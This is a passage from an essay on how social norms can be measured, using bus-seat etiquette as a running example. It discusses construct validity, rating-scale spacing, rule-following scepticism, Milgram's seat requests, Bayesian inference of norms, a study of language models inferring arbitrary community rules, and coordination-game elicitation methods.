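Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, proposed a way to test a measure of something that nobody can yet define precisely. They argue that a construct gets its meaning from a network of laws that connect it to other constructs and to observable things. Researchers derive predictions from the network and check whether the scores match them.

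They imagine a test offered as a measure of proneness to anxiety. Its scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That correlation alone could equally mean that the test measures academic ambition. But suppose the scores also correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the students are, at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or career aims. Anxiety then explains the pattern much better than ambition does.

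As with the thermometer, people can come to trust a measure more than the judgements that first supported it. Psychologists first valued Alfred Binet's intelligence scale because it tended to agree with schoolteachers' opinions. By 1955, if a child scored 135 and three teachers called the child stupid, psychologists trusted the score and looked for reasons the teachers might be mistaken.

Suppose a score of bus riders' beliefs about what others approve of measures a social norm. Then riders who stay seated should meet more disapproval where the score is high, and changing those beliefs should change how many people stand. If a prediction fails, the failure alone does not show which of Cronbach and Meehl's three possible reasons explains it: the test does not measure the construct, the theoretical network behind the prediction is wrong, or the experiment was badly designed.

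The method also requires the people who use a test to accept roughly the same network. If one psychologist counts only open assault as aggression and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence will persuade the second that a test measures aggressiveness and the first that it does not. Theorists of norms disagree in a similar way. Suppose a score for Route A was high before the posters went up and stayed the same when riders began to stand. On Bicchieri's account, this would be evidence that the score measures the norm, but Brennan and his co-authors would count it as evidence against the score, because they think the posters created the norm. Construct validation therefore requires agreed predictions instead of an agreed definition. This is a weaker requirement, but research on norms only partly meets it.

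Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, ask for less theory. For them, reliability is agreement between two very similar ways of measuring a trait, and validity is agreement between two very different ways. A measure should also correlate less with measures of other traits than with a different measure of its own. Many tests fail. In data that Kelley and Krey published in 1934, schoolchildren rated one another's character and also took a word-association test meant to reveal the same traits:

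| Pair of scores | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Courtesy and honesty, both rated by peers | 0.74 |
| Courtesy rated by peers, courtesy from the word test | 0.13 |
| Honesty rated by peers, honesty from the word test | 0.12 |
| Honesty rated by peers, courtesy from the word test | 0.14 |

The method mattered far more than the trait. The children probably gave high marks on everything to those they thought well of. Someone who saw only their ratings might have concluded that courteous children are honest. Two questionnaires about norms could give similar results for the same kind of reason, for instance because some people agree with any statement they are given.

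When two methods disagree, Campbell and Fiske suggest that one or both may be bad, or that the trait may not be a single thing. The last explanation fits the bus routes. Few researchers check which explanation is right. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that most psychologists talk about construct validity without testing it, so nobody knows whether many popular measures are valid.

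### Whether there is anything to measure

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden object in *The concept of validity* (2004) that this tradition focuses on correlation and meaning when it should focus on existence and causes. They define a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. Correlation is not enough. For example, the number of wet umbrellas on a bus correlates with the number of cars using their wipers, but counting umbrellas does not measure wiper use, because rain causes both.

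On this view, something can be measured before anyone can define it. If temperature exists and makes mercury expand, then early thermometers measured it, even though their owners could not have said what it was. But the thing being measured must exist. In an earlier paper, *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, the same three researchers argue that statistical models with a latent variable make consistent sense only if the variable is real. For norms, that is the point in dispute, since Axelrod would deny that Route A has a norm that could cause anything.

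The earlier paper also warns that a causal claim about differences between people does not establish what happens inside any one of them. Similarly, a difference in norms might explain why more people stand on one route than on another without explaining why a particular rider stood.

A more practical weakness is that the definition accepts poor instruments as valid. If differences in norms cause even some of the difference between two cities in how often people offer seats, a count of offers is valid for measuring the norm, even if other things, such as the presence of someone dressed as Batman, also affect it. Anyone using the count still needs to know how large those other effects are.

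### Causes and composites

The causal view fits temperature, which makes mercury, alcohol and air expand. Because these indicators have a common cause, they should correlate, and a researcher can drop one without changing what the rest measure. Socioeconomic status is different because researchers construct it from income, education and perhaps neighbourhood. Losing a job lowers a person's status, but the lower status did not cause the loss of income. The components need not correlate, and leaving one out changes what the total means.

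If Lawless is right that norms are more basic than individual attitudes, a norm could be a common cause of what people say, do and expect, and a high Cronbach's alpha among those indicators would be encouraging. Brennan and his co-authors instead hold that a norm is made up of attitudes and knowledge of those attitudes, in which case alpha is little help in judging a measure. Route A, where approval is common but knowledge of it is rare, would have a low alpha even if nothing were wrong with the survey.

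A composite measure also requires someone to choose the weights. For each route, it might combine the share of riders who think one ought to stand, the share who expect most others to stand, and the share who believe most others approve. Suppose these are 85%, 25% and 35% on Route A and 30%, 90% and 90% on Route B. If all three count equally, Route B leads by 70 to about 48. If the first figure, private approval, counts for 70% and the other two for 15% each, Route A leads by 68.5 to 48. A researcher could choose the weights that best predict conduct, for example, but the result would be an index of whatever predicts conduct, and someone interested in blame might need a different one.

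### What the statistics leave out

*Is Construct Validation Valid?* (Alexandrova and Haybron, 2016) examines how researchers validate questionnaires about happiness and life satisfaction. Researchers are supposed to start from a plausible conception of what they want to measure, use statistics to see whether the answers fit together, and then check the scores against everything else they know. Alexandrova and Haybron defend this method in principle and compare it to Chang's account of temperature, but they argue that in practice researchers rush through the concepts and rely on the statistics.

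One problem is that "plausible" is a loose standard. Two scales might both correlate with money, health and friendship, one most strongly with money and the other with friendship, and both could pass as measures of well-being. Choosing between them requires a view of what well-being is. Another problem is the choice of items. PANAS, a popular questionnaire about mood, came from a long list of English words for moods that was shortened using factor analysis. The final version includes "alert" and "attentive" but has no items for joy, sadness or stress.

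Factor analysis could do even more damage to a scale of norms, because it relies on differences between people's answers. If every rider says it is wrong to push an elderly woman out of her seat, the answers do not differ and the question is dropped. The scale would then omit the strongest norm on the bus and consist mostly of disputed points of etiquette.

Alexandrova and Haybron propose a further test, which they call normative validity: a measure should reflect what is important about the thing it measures. This test suits well-being, which is worth having. It is harder to apply to norms, because a researcher can report that a community forbids left-handed writing without deciding whether the ban is good. But some decisions about a norm scale are still value judgments, such as whether a rule against theft should count for more than a rule about queueing, or whose approval matters. Alexandrova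 and Haybron admit that philosophers disagree about such questions, and ask only that researchers discuss them at least briefly when they validate a measure, which seems a modest request.

### Is appropriateness a quantity?

The Australian psychologist Joel Michell has raised a prior question, whether the attribute is a quantity at all. The order in which runners finish a race does not show how far apart they were. Appropriateness might have only an order, with no distances between its levels. If it is a quantity, there must be a fact about whether the step from "very inappropriate" to "somewhat inappropriate" is as large as the step from "somewhat appropriate" to "very appropriate". Michell regards the claim that an attribute is a quantity as a hypothesis that needs evidence, and criticises psychologists for assuming it whenever they attach numbers to answers.

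In 1964 Duncan Luce and John Tukey showed that the order of cases, without any numbers, can sometimes provide evidence that an attribute is a quantity. Suppose that staying seated is worse the frailer the standing passenger is and the longer the journey, and that the two effects add up. Then if ignoring one passenger is worse than ignoring another on a short journey, it must also be worse on a long one. Adding up also implies other conditions, which involve three or more levels of each factor and are harder to satisfy by accident. Because people's answers contain errors, a few violations would not settle whether the effects add up.

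Without such evidence, averages are risky. Suppose 100 people rate two actions using four categories, the same number as in a well-known task by the economists Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber. One action is telling a younger rider to give up their seat to the elderly woman, and the other is waiting two stops before offering her your own.

| | Telling another rider to stand | Offering a seat after two stops |
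|---|---|---|
| Very inappropriate | 30 | 5 |
| Somewhat inappropriate | 10 | 25 |
| Somewhat appropriate | 10 | 65 |
| Very appropriate | 50 | 5 |
| Mean if the categories score 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.80 | 2.70 |
| Mean if the categories score 0, 2, 3, 4 | 2.50 | 2.65 |

Both sets of scores keep the categories in order. Lowering only the lowest category's score by one point reverses which action has the higher mean, although nobody has changed an answer.

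To see why, call the three gaps between neighbouring scores *a*, *b* and *c*, starting from the bottom. An action gains *a* for each person who rates it above the lowest category, *b* for each who rates it above the second, and *c* for each who rates it above the third. The shares are 70%, 60% and 50% for telling another rider to stand, and 95%, 70% and 5% for the late offer. The first mean minus the second is therefore

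−0.25*a* − 0.10*b* + 0.45*c*.

This comes to +0.10 with equal gaps of 1 and −0.15 with *a* = 2. If one action had at least as large a share as the other above every cut-off, no two terms would have opposite signs, so no choice of gaps could reverse the order. Researchers could then rank the two actions without settling Michell's question.

### Tests for a measure of norms

Any proposed measure of norms should pass these tests:

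1. Its authors state whose norm it is, in what situation, and whether they mean conduct, approval, expectations or a mixture.
2. If it is a mixture, the conclusions survive other reasonable weights, or the authors give a reason for theirs.
3. Asking again, or asking in slightly different words, gives much the same result.
4. A very different method puts the same cases in roughly the same order, and the two agree with each other better than either agrees with a measure of something else, such as personal helpfulness.
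5. The score changes when researchers change the attitudes or expectations that the norm is supposed to involve, and not when a man in a bat costume gets on.
6. It covers rules that nobody disputes as well as those that people argue about.
7. Rankings by average score hold however one spaces the categories, unless there is evidence for a particular spacing.

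## Can an unstated rule be recovered from what people do?

The most direct way to measure a norm is to watch what people do and work out which rule they are following. Philosophers have a well-known argument for doubting that this can work, using an example from arithmetic.

### Too many rules fit

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines a teacher training a pupil to add 2. The pupil writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1000, but then writes 1004, 1008, 1012 and thinks he is carrying on in the same way. Everything he wrote up to 1000 fits both the teacher's rule and the rule "add 2 up to 1000 and 4 after that".

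Saul Kripke built a more radical argument on this in 1982. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains it with a person who has never dealt with numbers larger than 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic objects that she ought to answer 5, because by "plus" she has always meant "quaddition". Quaddition gives the same result as addition for small numbers and 5 for everything else, so every sum she has done fits both rules.

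The sceptic grants the person a perfect memory and access to every fact about her own mind and behaviour, then asks which of those facts makes it true that she meant addition. An instruction in her head cannot be that fact, because she could have meant its words in a deviant way too. Her dispositions cannot be that fact either, because some numbers are too large for her to have any disposition to add them, and the sceptic can redefine quaddition to differ from addition only for those numbers. Dispositions also concern what she will answer rather than what she ought to answer, which is what a rule specifies.

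Kripke found it intolerable to conclude that nobody means anything, so he looked for a way to accept the argument while avoiding that conclusion. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, he presented the argument as Wittgenstein's as it had struck him, not as a faithful report of Wittgenstein.

This argument matters less for measurement than it first appears. If it is sound, it applies to written rules as much as to unwritten ones, since riders could interpret the words of TriMet's notice in deviant ways too. It therefore gives no reason to think implicit norms are harder to measure than explicit ones. It also does not prevent accurate prediction, because someone who assumes that the pupil is adding 2 will be right five hundred times in a row.

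Limited evidence is a more practical problem, because the rival rules on a bus are plausible. "Stand for old people" and "stand for people who look unsteady" require the same action for most of the passengers who board. Suppose the rule depends only on whether the standing passenger is old, unsteady or carrying something heavy. These three yes-or-no features give eight kinds of passenger. A rule has to settle whether to stand for each kind, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. If researchers have seen clear verdicts on five of the eight kinds, 2³ = 8 rules still fit the evidence.

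Watching another thousand passengers of those five kinds would still leave eight possible rules. A clear verdict on one missing kind, such as a steady seventy-year-old with no bags, would cut that to four. Researchers should therefore look for unusual cases, or stage them, instead of collecting more of the usual ones. They also have to guess which features matter, because adding a fourth feature raises the number of possible rules to 65,536.

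### Whether there is a shared rule to find

Stephen Turner, a philosopher of social science, doubts that people share tacit rules at all. In *The Social Theory of Practices* (1994), he asks how the same rule could get into many people's heads when nobody can state it. Each person sees different examples, receives different corrections and forms their own habits, so similar conduct is poor evidence of an identical rule. Two riders may both stand when the elderly woman boards, though one learned to do so from a grandmother who complained about her knees and the other by copying a father who stood for every woman.

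Turner's doubt is more serious for measurement than Kripke's because it concerns what causes people's behaviour. If riders have only separate habits, a score for "the norm on this route" does not measure a shared rule in the causal sense used by Borsboom and his co-authors. The score may still summarise the habits and predict what riders will do.

The doubt is partly testable. If riders' habits only happen to overlap, riders should agree about common cases and disagree about rare ones. The rider who learned from his grandmother would stay seated for a healthy woman of thirty, while the one who copied his father would stand. If riders agree even about situations that few of them have faced, their habits are similar enough for "shared rule" to be a fair description. The test could not show that every rider has the same rule in mind, but most accounts of norms do not require that.

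Robert Brandom, in *Making It Explicit* (1994), looks for norms in the way people treat one another's conduct as correct or incorrect. A disapproving look at a rider who stays seated marks his conduct as a mistake rather than an exception the rule allows. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2025) describe similar reactions on escalators, where people tut at someone who blocks the way, stand very close behind or push past with an "excuse me!". In their view, these small sanctions express what the majority thinks and so create or maintain the norm.

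Observing how people correct one another does not answer Kripke's sceptic, who can ask which rule the correctors were following. Brandom recognises that a pattern of sanctions fits many rules, just as a pattern of conduct does, and that people can sanction one another wrongly. He concludes that correcting is itself subject to norms, so an observer never reaches plain facts that settle what the rule is.

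Researchers can also study how people correct each other, which can distinguish rules that behavior alone does not. An observer writing in Metropolitics watched bus passengers ignore the rules about eating, drinking and listening to music. The same passengers reliably gave up the marked seats when elderly or disabled riders boarded, and they chided anyone who was less than accommodating to a passenger in a wheelchair.

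Corrections are rare, however. The British Psychological Society describes research by Berger and Hevenstone in which nearly half of littering acts in Switzerland drew some response, often no more than a shake of the head, as did a third in New York. Bystanders intervened directly in 10% of cases in Switzerland and 4% in New York. An observer who stayed for an afternoon could easily see several violations and no reaction, and conclude that nobody minded.

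### When something other than a norm explains the pattern

Even if researchers describe a pattern correctly, a norm may not be what produces it. Görges and Nosenzo (2020), in *Measuring Social Norms in Economics*, show this with a model of why women on average do less paid work than men. Person *i* chooses how much of her time, *t*, to spend in paid work, so as to maximise

*U*ᵢ(*M*(*w*ᵢ, *t*ᵢ), *C*(1 − *t*ᵢ); *N*(*t*ᵢ, *t*ᴳ)).

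*M* is what she can buy, which rises with her wage *w* and her working time. *C* is the remaining time, which she spends at home with her child. *N* is her peers' approval, which falls once she works longer than *t*ᴳ, the most a gender norm allows a woman to work.

Görges and Nosenzo leave the function general, but some invented figures illustrate the difficulty. Suppose everyone divides 80 hours a week between work and home, each hour of work is worth its wage in euros, and *h* hours at home are worth *B* × ln(*h*). An extra hour at home is then worth about *B*/*h*, and without a norm a person works until this value equals the wage.

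| Person | Wage | *B* | Cost of disapproval per hour above 30 | Hours worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man | €20 | 800 | None | 40 |
| A woman on lower pay | €16 | 800 | None | 30 |
| A woman who values time at home more | €20 | 1,000 | None | 30 |
| A woman who faces a gender norm | €20 | 800 | €4 or more | 30 |

At 30 hours, the woman who faces the norm would gain €20 from another hour of work and lose time at home worth about €16. Disapproval worth €4 is therefore enough to stop her, as a €4 pay cut would be. A researcher who saw only the last column could not tell the three women apart. Raising the low-paid woman's wage to €20 would distinguish her from the others, since she would then work 40 hours, but the other two would still look alike.

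Finding one of the alternative causes does not rule out a norm. Görges and Nosenzo point out that employers may discriminate more where gender norms are stronger, in which case the norm works partly through wages. The norm may also affect how much women value time at home.

Shortly before German reunification, over 90% of East German women were in the labour force, almost the same share as men. In West Germany the figure was no more than 60%, nearly 25 percentage points below that of men. Mothers in the East still do more paid work than mothers in the West, and this difference could have several causes. People often cite it as proof that socialism left behind more equal gender norms, but eastern employers also have decades of experience with working mothers, which may make them less inclined to discriminate, and the East still has more public childcare. A government that wants more mothers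 in work needs to know which explanation is right, because new nurseries may achieve little if mothers expect their peers to condemn them for using childcare.

Görges and Nosenzo conclude that researchers have to measure beliefs about approval directly. They add that even these measurements would not prove that the norm affects behaviour. To prove that, researchers would need to see whether behaviour changes when something external changes the norm.

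Morning toothbrushing is a simpler example of a pattern that can be explained without a norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts it with salary negotiations, in which people would not ask for pay that matched their education if they expected employers to pay by seniority. Changing what people expect of others should therefore change how they negotiate, but not whether they brush their teeth.

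With the Ik, the risk was that an observer would miss a norm. Turnbull reported that they hunted alone and also went out of their way to avoid receiving gifts, which would have put them under an obligation. Avoiding gifts is better evidence of a norm than hunting alone, because a hungry person has an obvious reason to keep food but no obvious reason to avoid being given it. The facts are disputed. Bernd Heine, a linguist who later worked among the Ik, rejected much of Turnbull's portrait of them in 1985.

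Researchers can apply the same reasoning without relying on the Ik. They can look for avoidance elsewhere by comparing moments when a duty could arise with moments when it could not. If riders look down at their phones more often when an elderly passenger gets on than when a teenager does, they probably know a rule they would rather not follow.

### Breaking a rule to see what happens

Researchers can create violations instead of waiting for them. The American sociologist Harold Garfinkel set his students exercises in which they broke the rules themselves. *Studies in Ethnomethodology* (Garfinkel, 1967) describes 25 ordinary conversations in which 23 of the students insisted that a friend or acquaintance explain perfectly clear remarks. When a woman mentioned that she had had a flat tyre, the student asked what she meant. She looked stunned, then answered with hostility that a flat tyre was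 a flat tyre. Other people asked whether the student was ill.

In a longer exercise, students spent between 15 minutes and an hour at home behaving as if they were lodgers. They were polite and formal, and spoke only when spoken to. *Researching the Real World* (Harvey, 2012) reports that 9 of 49 students could not go through with it. Some families reacted with shock, embarrassment or anger, and demanded to know what was wrong.

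Such reactions show that the students had upset an expectation, but not which expectation or what kind. People ask "Are you sick?" when someone behaves unpredictably, and the question need not imply that the behaviour is wrong. The anger about the flat tyre looks more like a response to a broken norm, though the norm might have been "don't ask pointless questions", "don't make fun of your friends" or "trust people to mean what they say". The exercises also had no comparison group. Garfinkel called them demonstrations and not, strictly speaking, experiments.

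He also objected in principle to treating common understandings as a measurable amount of agreement. As evidence, he gave a conversation in which a husband tells his wife that their son managed to put a penny in a parking meter without being picked up. She asks whether he took the boy to the record store. Neither of them mentions that the boy is four, that he used to be too short to reach the meter, or that parking means father and son must have stopped somewhere. The meaning of each remark depends on the couple's history and on what they say next, so a researcher has no fixed list of points on which to score their agreement.

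Another of Garfinkel's exercises suggests how much this affects the observation of norms. He had students act as lodgers in their own homes and write down what they saw their families do. One described a short, stocky man who came in, kissed him on the cheek and asked how school had been. The description may be accurate, but a reader who does not know that the man is the student's father cannot tell whether the kiss was proper. Observers need to know people's relationships before they can classify what they see. This makes measurement laborious, but the conclusion is weaker than Garfinkel's. Strangers on a bus share little history, so observers can record much of what matters between them, such as age, frailty and who was sitting where.

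The psychologist Stanley Milgram, famous for his experiments on obedience, had his students break a rule on the New York subway. According to Slate, the idea came from his mother-in-law, who wanted to know why young people no longer gave up their seats to grey-haired women. Milgram wondered what would happen if someone simply asked. Luo (2004), in *Excuse Me. May I Have Your Seat?*, describes the experiment that followed in 1972, which Milgram later wrote up with John Sabini. Ten students worked in pairs, one asking and the other observing. They approached equal numbers of men and women, and equal numbers of people over and under 40, and put the request in four ways:

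| Request | Riders who gave up a seat |
|---|---|
| "Excuse me. May I have your seat?" | 68% |
| The same request in a written note | About 50% |
| The same request, after the rider had overheard the student asking a stranger whether it would be all right | 42% |
| The same request, with the explanation that it was hard to read a book standing up | 38% |

The rule under test was that seats belong to whoever takes them first, and nobody asks for one without a good reason. Of the 41 people who heard the bare request, 68% gave way, so the rule hardly seems to exist if judged by what riders did. But fewer gave way when they heard about the book or overheard the conversation, which suggests another explanation. Riders who heard no reason may have assumed that the stranger was ill, which the mention of the book ruled out. Those who overheard the conversation also had time to prepare a refusal.

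Better evidence of the rule came from the people who broke it. At first Milgram could not get the words out, and when a man finally gave up his seat, Milgram felt he had to look ill enough to deserve it. One of his students was afraid she would vomit. Her nausea also contaminated the results, since she suspected that riders gave up their seats because she looked sick.

The distress is also hard to interpret, because approaching strangers may be unpleasant whatever one asks for. If the same students had asked riders for the time as well, a comparison could have shown how much of the distress was about seats. One elderly woman's refusal was more informative than any of the percentages. She told a student that it would be reasonable for her to ask for his seat if she were standing, but that she was not going to give him hers. She had stated a condition that observers might have needed many journeys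 to work out.

When two reporters repeated the request in 2004 without giving a reason, 13 of 15 riders gave up their seats. This does not show that the norm had weakened, because the reporters asked so few people and did not control for their own appearance or tone of voice.

### Combining conduct and correction

*Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (Tan and Ong, 2019) models how people infer norms from what others do. In its example, a visitor to a canteen in a foreign country sees one diner return a tray, a second leave hers behind, and a third tell off the second. Each observation is weak evidence by itself, because the diner may be acting on a private desire, a norm or both. But since everyone in the canteen shares the norm, while desires vary from person to person, the visitor can learn about the norm by combining evidence from all of them.

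The calculation uses Bayes's rule. The odds that a norm exists are the odds before the observation, multiplied by how much more likely the observation is with a norm than without one:

P(norm | evidence) / P(no norm | evidence) = [P(norm) / P(no norm)] × [P(evidence | norm) / P(evidence | no norm)].

Suppose the visitor starts at even odds that there is a norm and sees ten diners return their trays. If a diner returns a tray with probability 0.9 with a norm and 0.6 without one, each returned tray multiplies the odds by 1.5. Ten multiply them by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, which makes the probability of a norm 98%.

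Now suppose the canteen refunds a deposit for each tray, so that diners would return a tray with probability 0.9 even without a norm. Each tray then multiplies the odds of a norm by 1, so the probability that one exists stays at 50% after any number of trays.

An eleventh diner leaves her tray on the table. Diners are equally unlikely to do this with or without a norm, so it doesn't change the probability that one exists. Then a stranger asks her to take it back, which gives the visitor stronger evidence of a norm than all the returned trays did. If strangers intervene in 10% of violations when there is a norm, as the Swiss did with littering, and in 1% when there is none, the odds of a norm rise tenfold and its probability rises to 91%. With New York's intervention rate of 4%, the probability would be 80%.

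The visitor learns much less from a violation that nobody challenges. On the Swiss figures, each one multiplies the odds by 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91, so it would take about 24 of them to cancel out one rebuke.

A visitor who is unsure whether there is a deposit learns little more from returned trays than one who knows there is. If she starts at even odds that a norm exists and thinks there is an even chance that diners get a refund, ten returned trays raise the probability of a norm to 66%, and further trays can never raise it above two-thirds. With the same starting odds, the limit is 1/(1 + *q*), where *q* is the probability of a motive that would produce equal compliance without a norm. To resolve her doubt about motives, the visitor has to find out whether there is a refund, or see how people react when someone leaves a tray.

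The calculation also assumes that diners decide independently. If nine of them copied the first, the ten trays might provide little more evidence than one, and one tray brings the probability only to 60%. The likelihoods also need justification. On Bicchieri's account, a norm can exist while nobody obeys it, so she could not set the probability of compliance under a norm at 0.9 without knowing what the diners expected of one another.

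Tan and Ong tested whether people reason in this way by giving 200 Americans two illustrated stories, one about returning a tray and one about dropping litter. Some participants estimated how likely people were to act in certain ways given various norms and desires, and Tan and Ong used these estimates to set the models' probabilities. Other participants saw what the characters did and then judged whether there was a norm. Their confidence fell when someone broke the supposed norm and rose again when a bystander objected, as the models predicted.

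The table shows how closely each model's predictions correlated with these judgements, which covered the characters' desires as well as the norm:

| Model | Returning a tray | Dropping litter |
|---|---|---|
| Norms affect desires, and both affect actions | 0.944 | 0.934 |
| Norms and desires affect actions independently | 0.974 | 0.887 |
| Norms affect actions only through desires | 0.981 | 0.828 |
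| Desires only | 0.944 | 0.772 |
| Norms only | 0.384 | 0.461 |

The high correlations in the tray story prove little, since a model with no norm did as well as the most complete one. The litter story distinguishes the models better, perhaps because a ban on littering more often conflicts with what people want to do. Neither story tests whether people's conclusions are correct. The participants were judging fictional characters, and most of them probably already knew the American norms about trays and litter.

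### Language models as newcomers

To test whether an observer finds the right rule, researchers need a community whose rule they know and the observer does not. In October 2026, Wynn, Satija and colleagues built such communities out of language models for *Reading the Room*. They used 48 arbitrary rules, such as including a lightning-bolt emoji in every message, beginning with the made-up word "gramblix", or using the word "true" exactly twice. No model could have learned from its training data that these were norms.

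In each community, two models that knew the rule discussed difficult exam questions with a newcomer that did not. If the newcomer's message followed the rule, the others shared their reasoning, which helped it answer correctly. Otherwise, they replied only "No response." The newcomer mostly watched at first and took part more often over the 50 questions.

A newcomer with only a record of its last ten discussions largely failed to follow the rules, even when it ran on a stronger model, Claude Sonnet. Its accuracy on the questions stayed below 0.3. Wynn and colleagues then added a component that rewrote the newcomer's messages to fit the community. The most successful version edited each message to resemble those of the other models, without stating a rule, and followed the rules about 61% of the time. A version that first wrote the rule down and then applied it followed the rules between 6%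 and 63% of the time, depending on the model it ran on.

These rates reflect more than how well the models inferred a rule. The models almost never used "true" exactly twice, but this may be because they count badly, not because they missed the rule. One model followed the rule about opening with "gramblix" 62% of the time but an equivalent rule about "zorbax" less than 2% of the time, although it had the same kind of evidence for both.

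A further experiment tested more directly whether newcomers could tell norms from habits. Wynn and colleagues gave individual members of the community quirks that nobody enforced, such as adding a star. The newcomers copied both the quirks and the rule, and many copied the quirks more often. In one case the rule was to include a lightning bolt, but the newcomer's written version also required a star and the words "side" and "velmish". Components designed to attend to refusals did somewhat better, but they made the same mistake.

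Making the quirks burdensome to copy did not help. For example, when messages were limited to 200 words and a community member opened each answer with a sonnet, the newcomers did not have room to copy everything. Most of them became much worse at both following the rule and answering the questions. Wynn and colleagues contrast this with research on young children, who also copy pointless actions but do so less when copying is burdensome.

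Most of the models in these experiments were small, so the strongest models of late 2026 might do better. The newcomers had access to the evidence they needed. If one member leaves out the star and still receives answers, the star cannot be compulsory. A newcomer could also have changed one feature of its messages at a time and noted which change led to a refusal. To run the same kind of test on a bus, researchers have to stage violations, as Milgram's students did.

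## Can norms be measured by asking people to rate actions?

Staging violations takes time, and researchers can stage only a few. It is much easier to describe an action and ask people how appropriate it is. This can work even for implicit norms, where people often cannot say what the rule is, because rating an action doesn't require them to state it. An English speaker can likewise reject "red big bus" without knowing why it sounds wrong.

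### Judging without a stated standard

Leibo and colleagues use restaurant tipping as an example. In many countries everyone knows that leaving nothing is unacceptable. The right amount depends on the restaurant, the service, the location and more, and diners could not agree on a formula, but they can still tell when a particular tip is too small. Leibo and colleagues conclude that people apply implicit norms by recognition, not reasoning. They compare this with obscenity, which US Supreme Court justice Potter Stewart could not define but said he knew when he saw it.

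Diners who are asked to state the standard for tipping will therefore give vague or conflicting answers, but a researcher can ask them to judge twenty particular tips and work out from their judgments how the acceptable minimum changes with the bill and the service.

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues studied people who were sure an act was wrong but could not explain why. They described private acts that seemed to harm nobody, such as eating one's dead pet dog or cleaning a toilet with the national flag. People who condemned an act would offer a reason, then drop it when reminded that it did not fit the story. For example, nobody could have fallen ill, because the dog was fully cooked. Eventually they ran out of reasons and laughed or stuttered, but still condemned the act. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding. Leibo and colleagues explain it as a conflict between people's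 implicit norm against the act and their explicit norm that harmless and fair actions are permissible.

Later researchers questioned how often people are really dumbfounded. In Haidt's best-known story, an adult brother and sister have sex once, use contraception and come to no harm. The psychologist Edward Royzman and two colleagues reported in 2015 that many people did not believe the siblings would escape harm. Someone who worries about damage to the siblings' relationship has a reason for their verdict, even if the story rules that damage out. Cillian McHugh and colleagues nevertheless found in 2017 that some people stood by their verdict while admitting they could not give a reason. Dumbfounding probably exists, but Haidt's interviews may have made it look more common than it is.

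This dispute hardly affects the case for ratings, because the tipping example does not depend on it. But it does reveal a risk that people who doubt part of a description will rate a different action from the one described. If a survey describes a healthy woman of seventy standing on a bus, some raters may still picture her as tired.

### Asking for opinions, then for guesses

The question "How appropriate is it to stay seated?" elicits a personal normative belief. Most accounts of norms also require some belief about what others think, so a researcher could ask how most people would rate the action. Görges and Nosenzo see two problems with this. Guessing other people's opinions takes effort, so respondents may give their own instead. Respondents may also misreport others' opinions to excuse their own behavior. For example, someone who never wore a mask on the bus during the Covid-19 pandemic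 might say that other passengers did not mind, while knowing that they did.

Economists try to solve both problems by paying people for accurate guesses. Bicchieri and Erte Xiao introduced one such procedure in 2009, and Charness, Dimant and colleagues (2025, *Experimental methods*) describe it in their review of ways to elicit norms. The procedure concerns the dictator game, in which one player (the dictator) decides how to divide a sum of money with another, who has no say.

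1. Participants read about the game and answer yes or no to whether the dictator should split the money about equally. They receive nothing for this answer, since nobody could check whether it was sincere.
2. They guess how many of the others said yes, and earn money if the guess matches the actual number.

The first stage measures personal normative beliefs and the second measures normative expectations, so the procedure can also detect pluralistic ignorance. On Route A, it would show that 85% of riders approve of standing up but most of them guess that far fewer do.

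People's answers depend on how the question is worded. Some researchers have asked what is fair, others what people should do, and others what is appropriate. Charness and colleagues warn that the word "fair" may lead participants to think of reward in proportion to contribution, even if they know that a norm of equal shares could also apply. A yes-or-no question about one action doesn't measure how people judge the alternatives. In later versions of the procedure, participants therefore judge several actions, or choose from four grades of appropriateness instead of two answers.

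A more serious worry is that people may give the respectable answer in the first stage. If they do, the second stage pays others for predicting those answers rather than what people really think. Görges and Nosenzo imagine a survey about contraception before marriage in a society that privately disapproves of it. Respondents might tell the researcher that they approve, expect others to do the same, and so earn money by reporting a norm that does not exist. Diego Aycinena and colleagues tested for this bias in 2024 and, according to Charness and colleagues, found only a small effect that was not statistically significant. They concluded that the bias is a threat only if people have a reason to misreport and realise that others had the same reason.

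### Paying people to agree

Krupka and Weber, in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, published in 2013, do without the first stage. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Participants read about a situation and a list of everything the person in it could do.
2. They rate each action as very socially inappropriate, somewhat socially inappropriate, somewhat socially appropriate or very socially appropriate.
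3. The experimenter draws one situation and one action at random. Participants earn a bonus if their rating of that action was the most common one in the session.
4. The researchers convert the four ratings to −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1, and average them for each action.

The third step turns the survey into a coordination game, in which players do well by making the same choice. Any rating earns the bonus if most people give it, so everyone could earn it by always ticking the box on the left. But participants cannot agree on this in advance, so they need a choice that stands out to all of them. The economist Thomas Schelling called such a choice a focal point. Krupka and Weber assume that when the question is about appropriateness, the obvious focal point is the norm. A rider who thinks young people do not have to give up their seats to the old should still rate staying seated as very inappropriate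 if she expects most others to.

They left out a neutral category because it might have become a focal point of its own. Görges and Nosenzo point out that having more categories lets the scale register finer differences between actions, but also makes it harder for participants to match one another's ratings, so they have less reason to try.

It is not entirely clear which beliefs the game elicits. If I expect you to report what you believe others consider appropriate, I have to guess your belief about their beliefs, and you may be guessing mine. Görges and Nosenzo note that this guessing can continue indefinitely. The number of levels makes no difference when everyone knows the norm and knows that the others know it, because every level then gives the same answer.

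The instructions can also conflict with the payments. In a replication at Maastricht University, the instructions defined socially appropriate behaviour as what most people agree is "correct" or "ethical", and added that someone might be angry at an inappropriate choice. But participants were also asked to answer truthfully, based on their own opinions, which is different from trying to match other people's answers.

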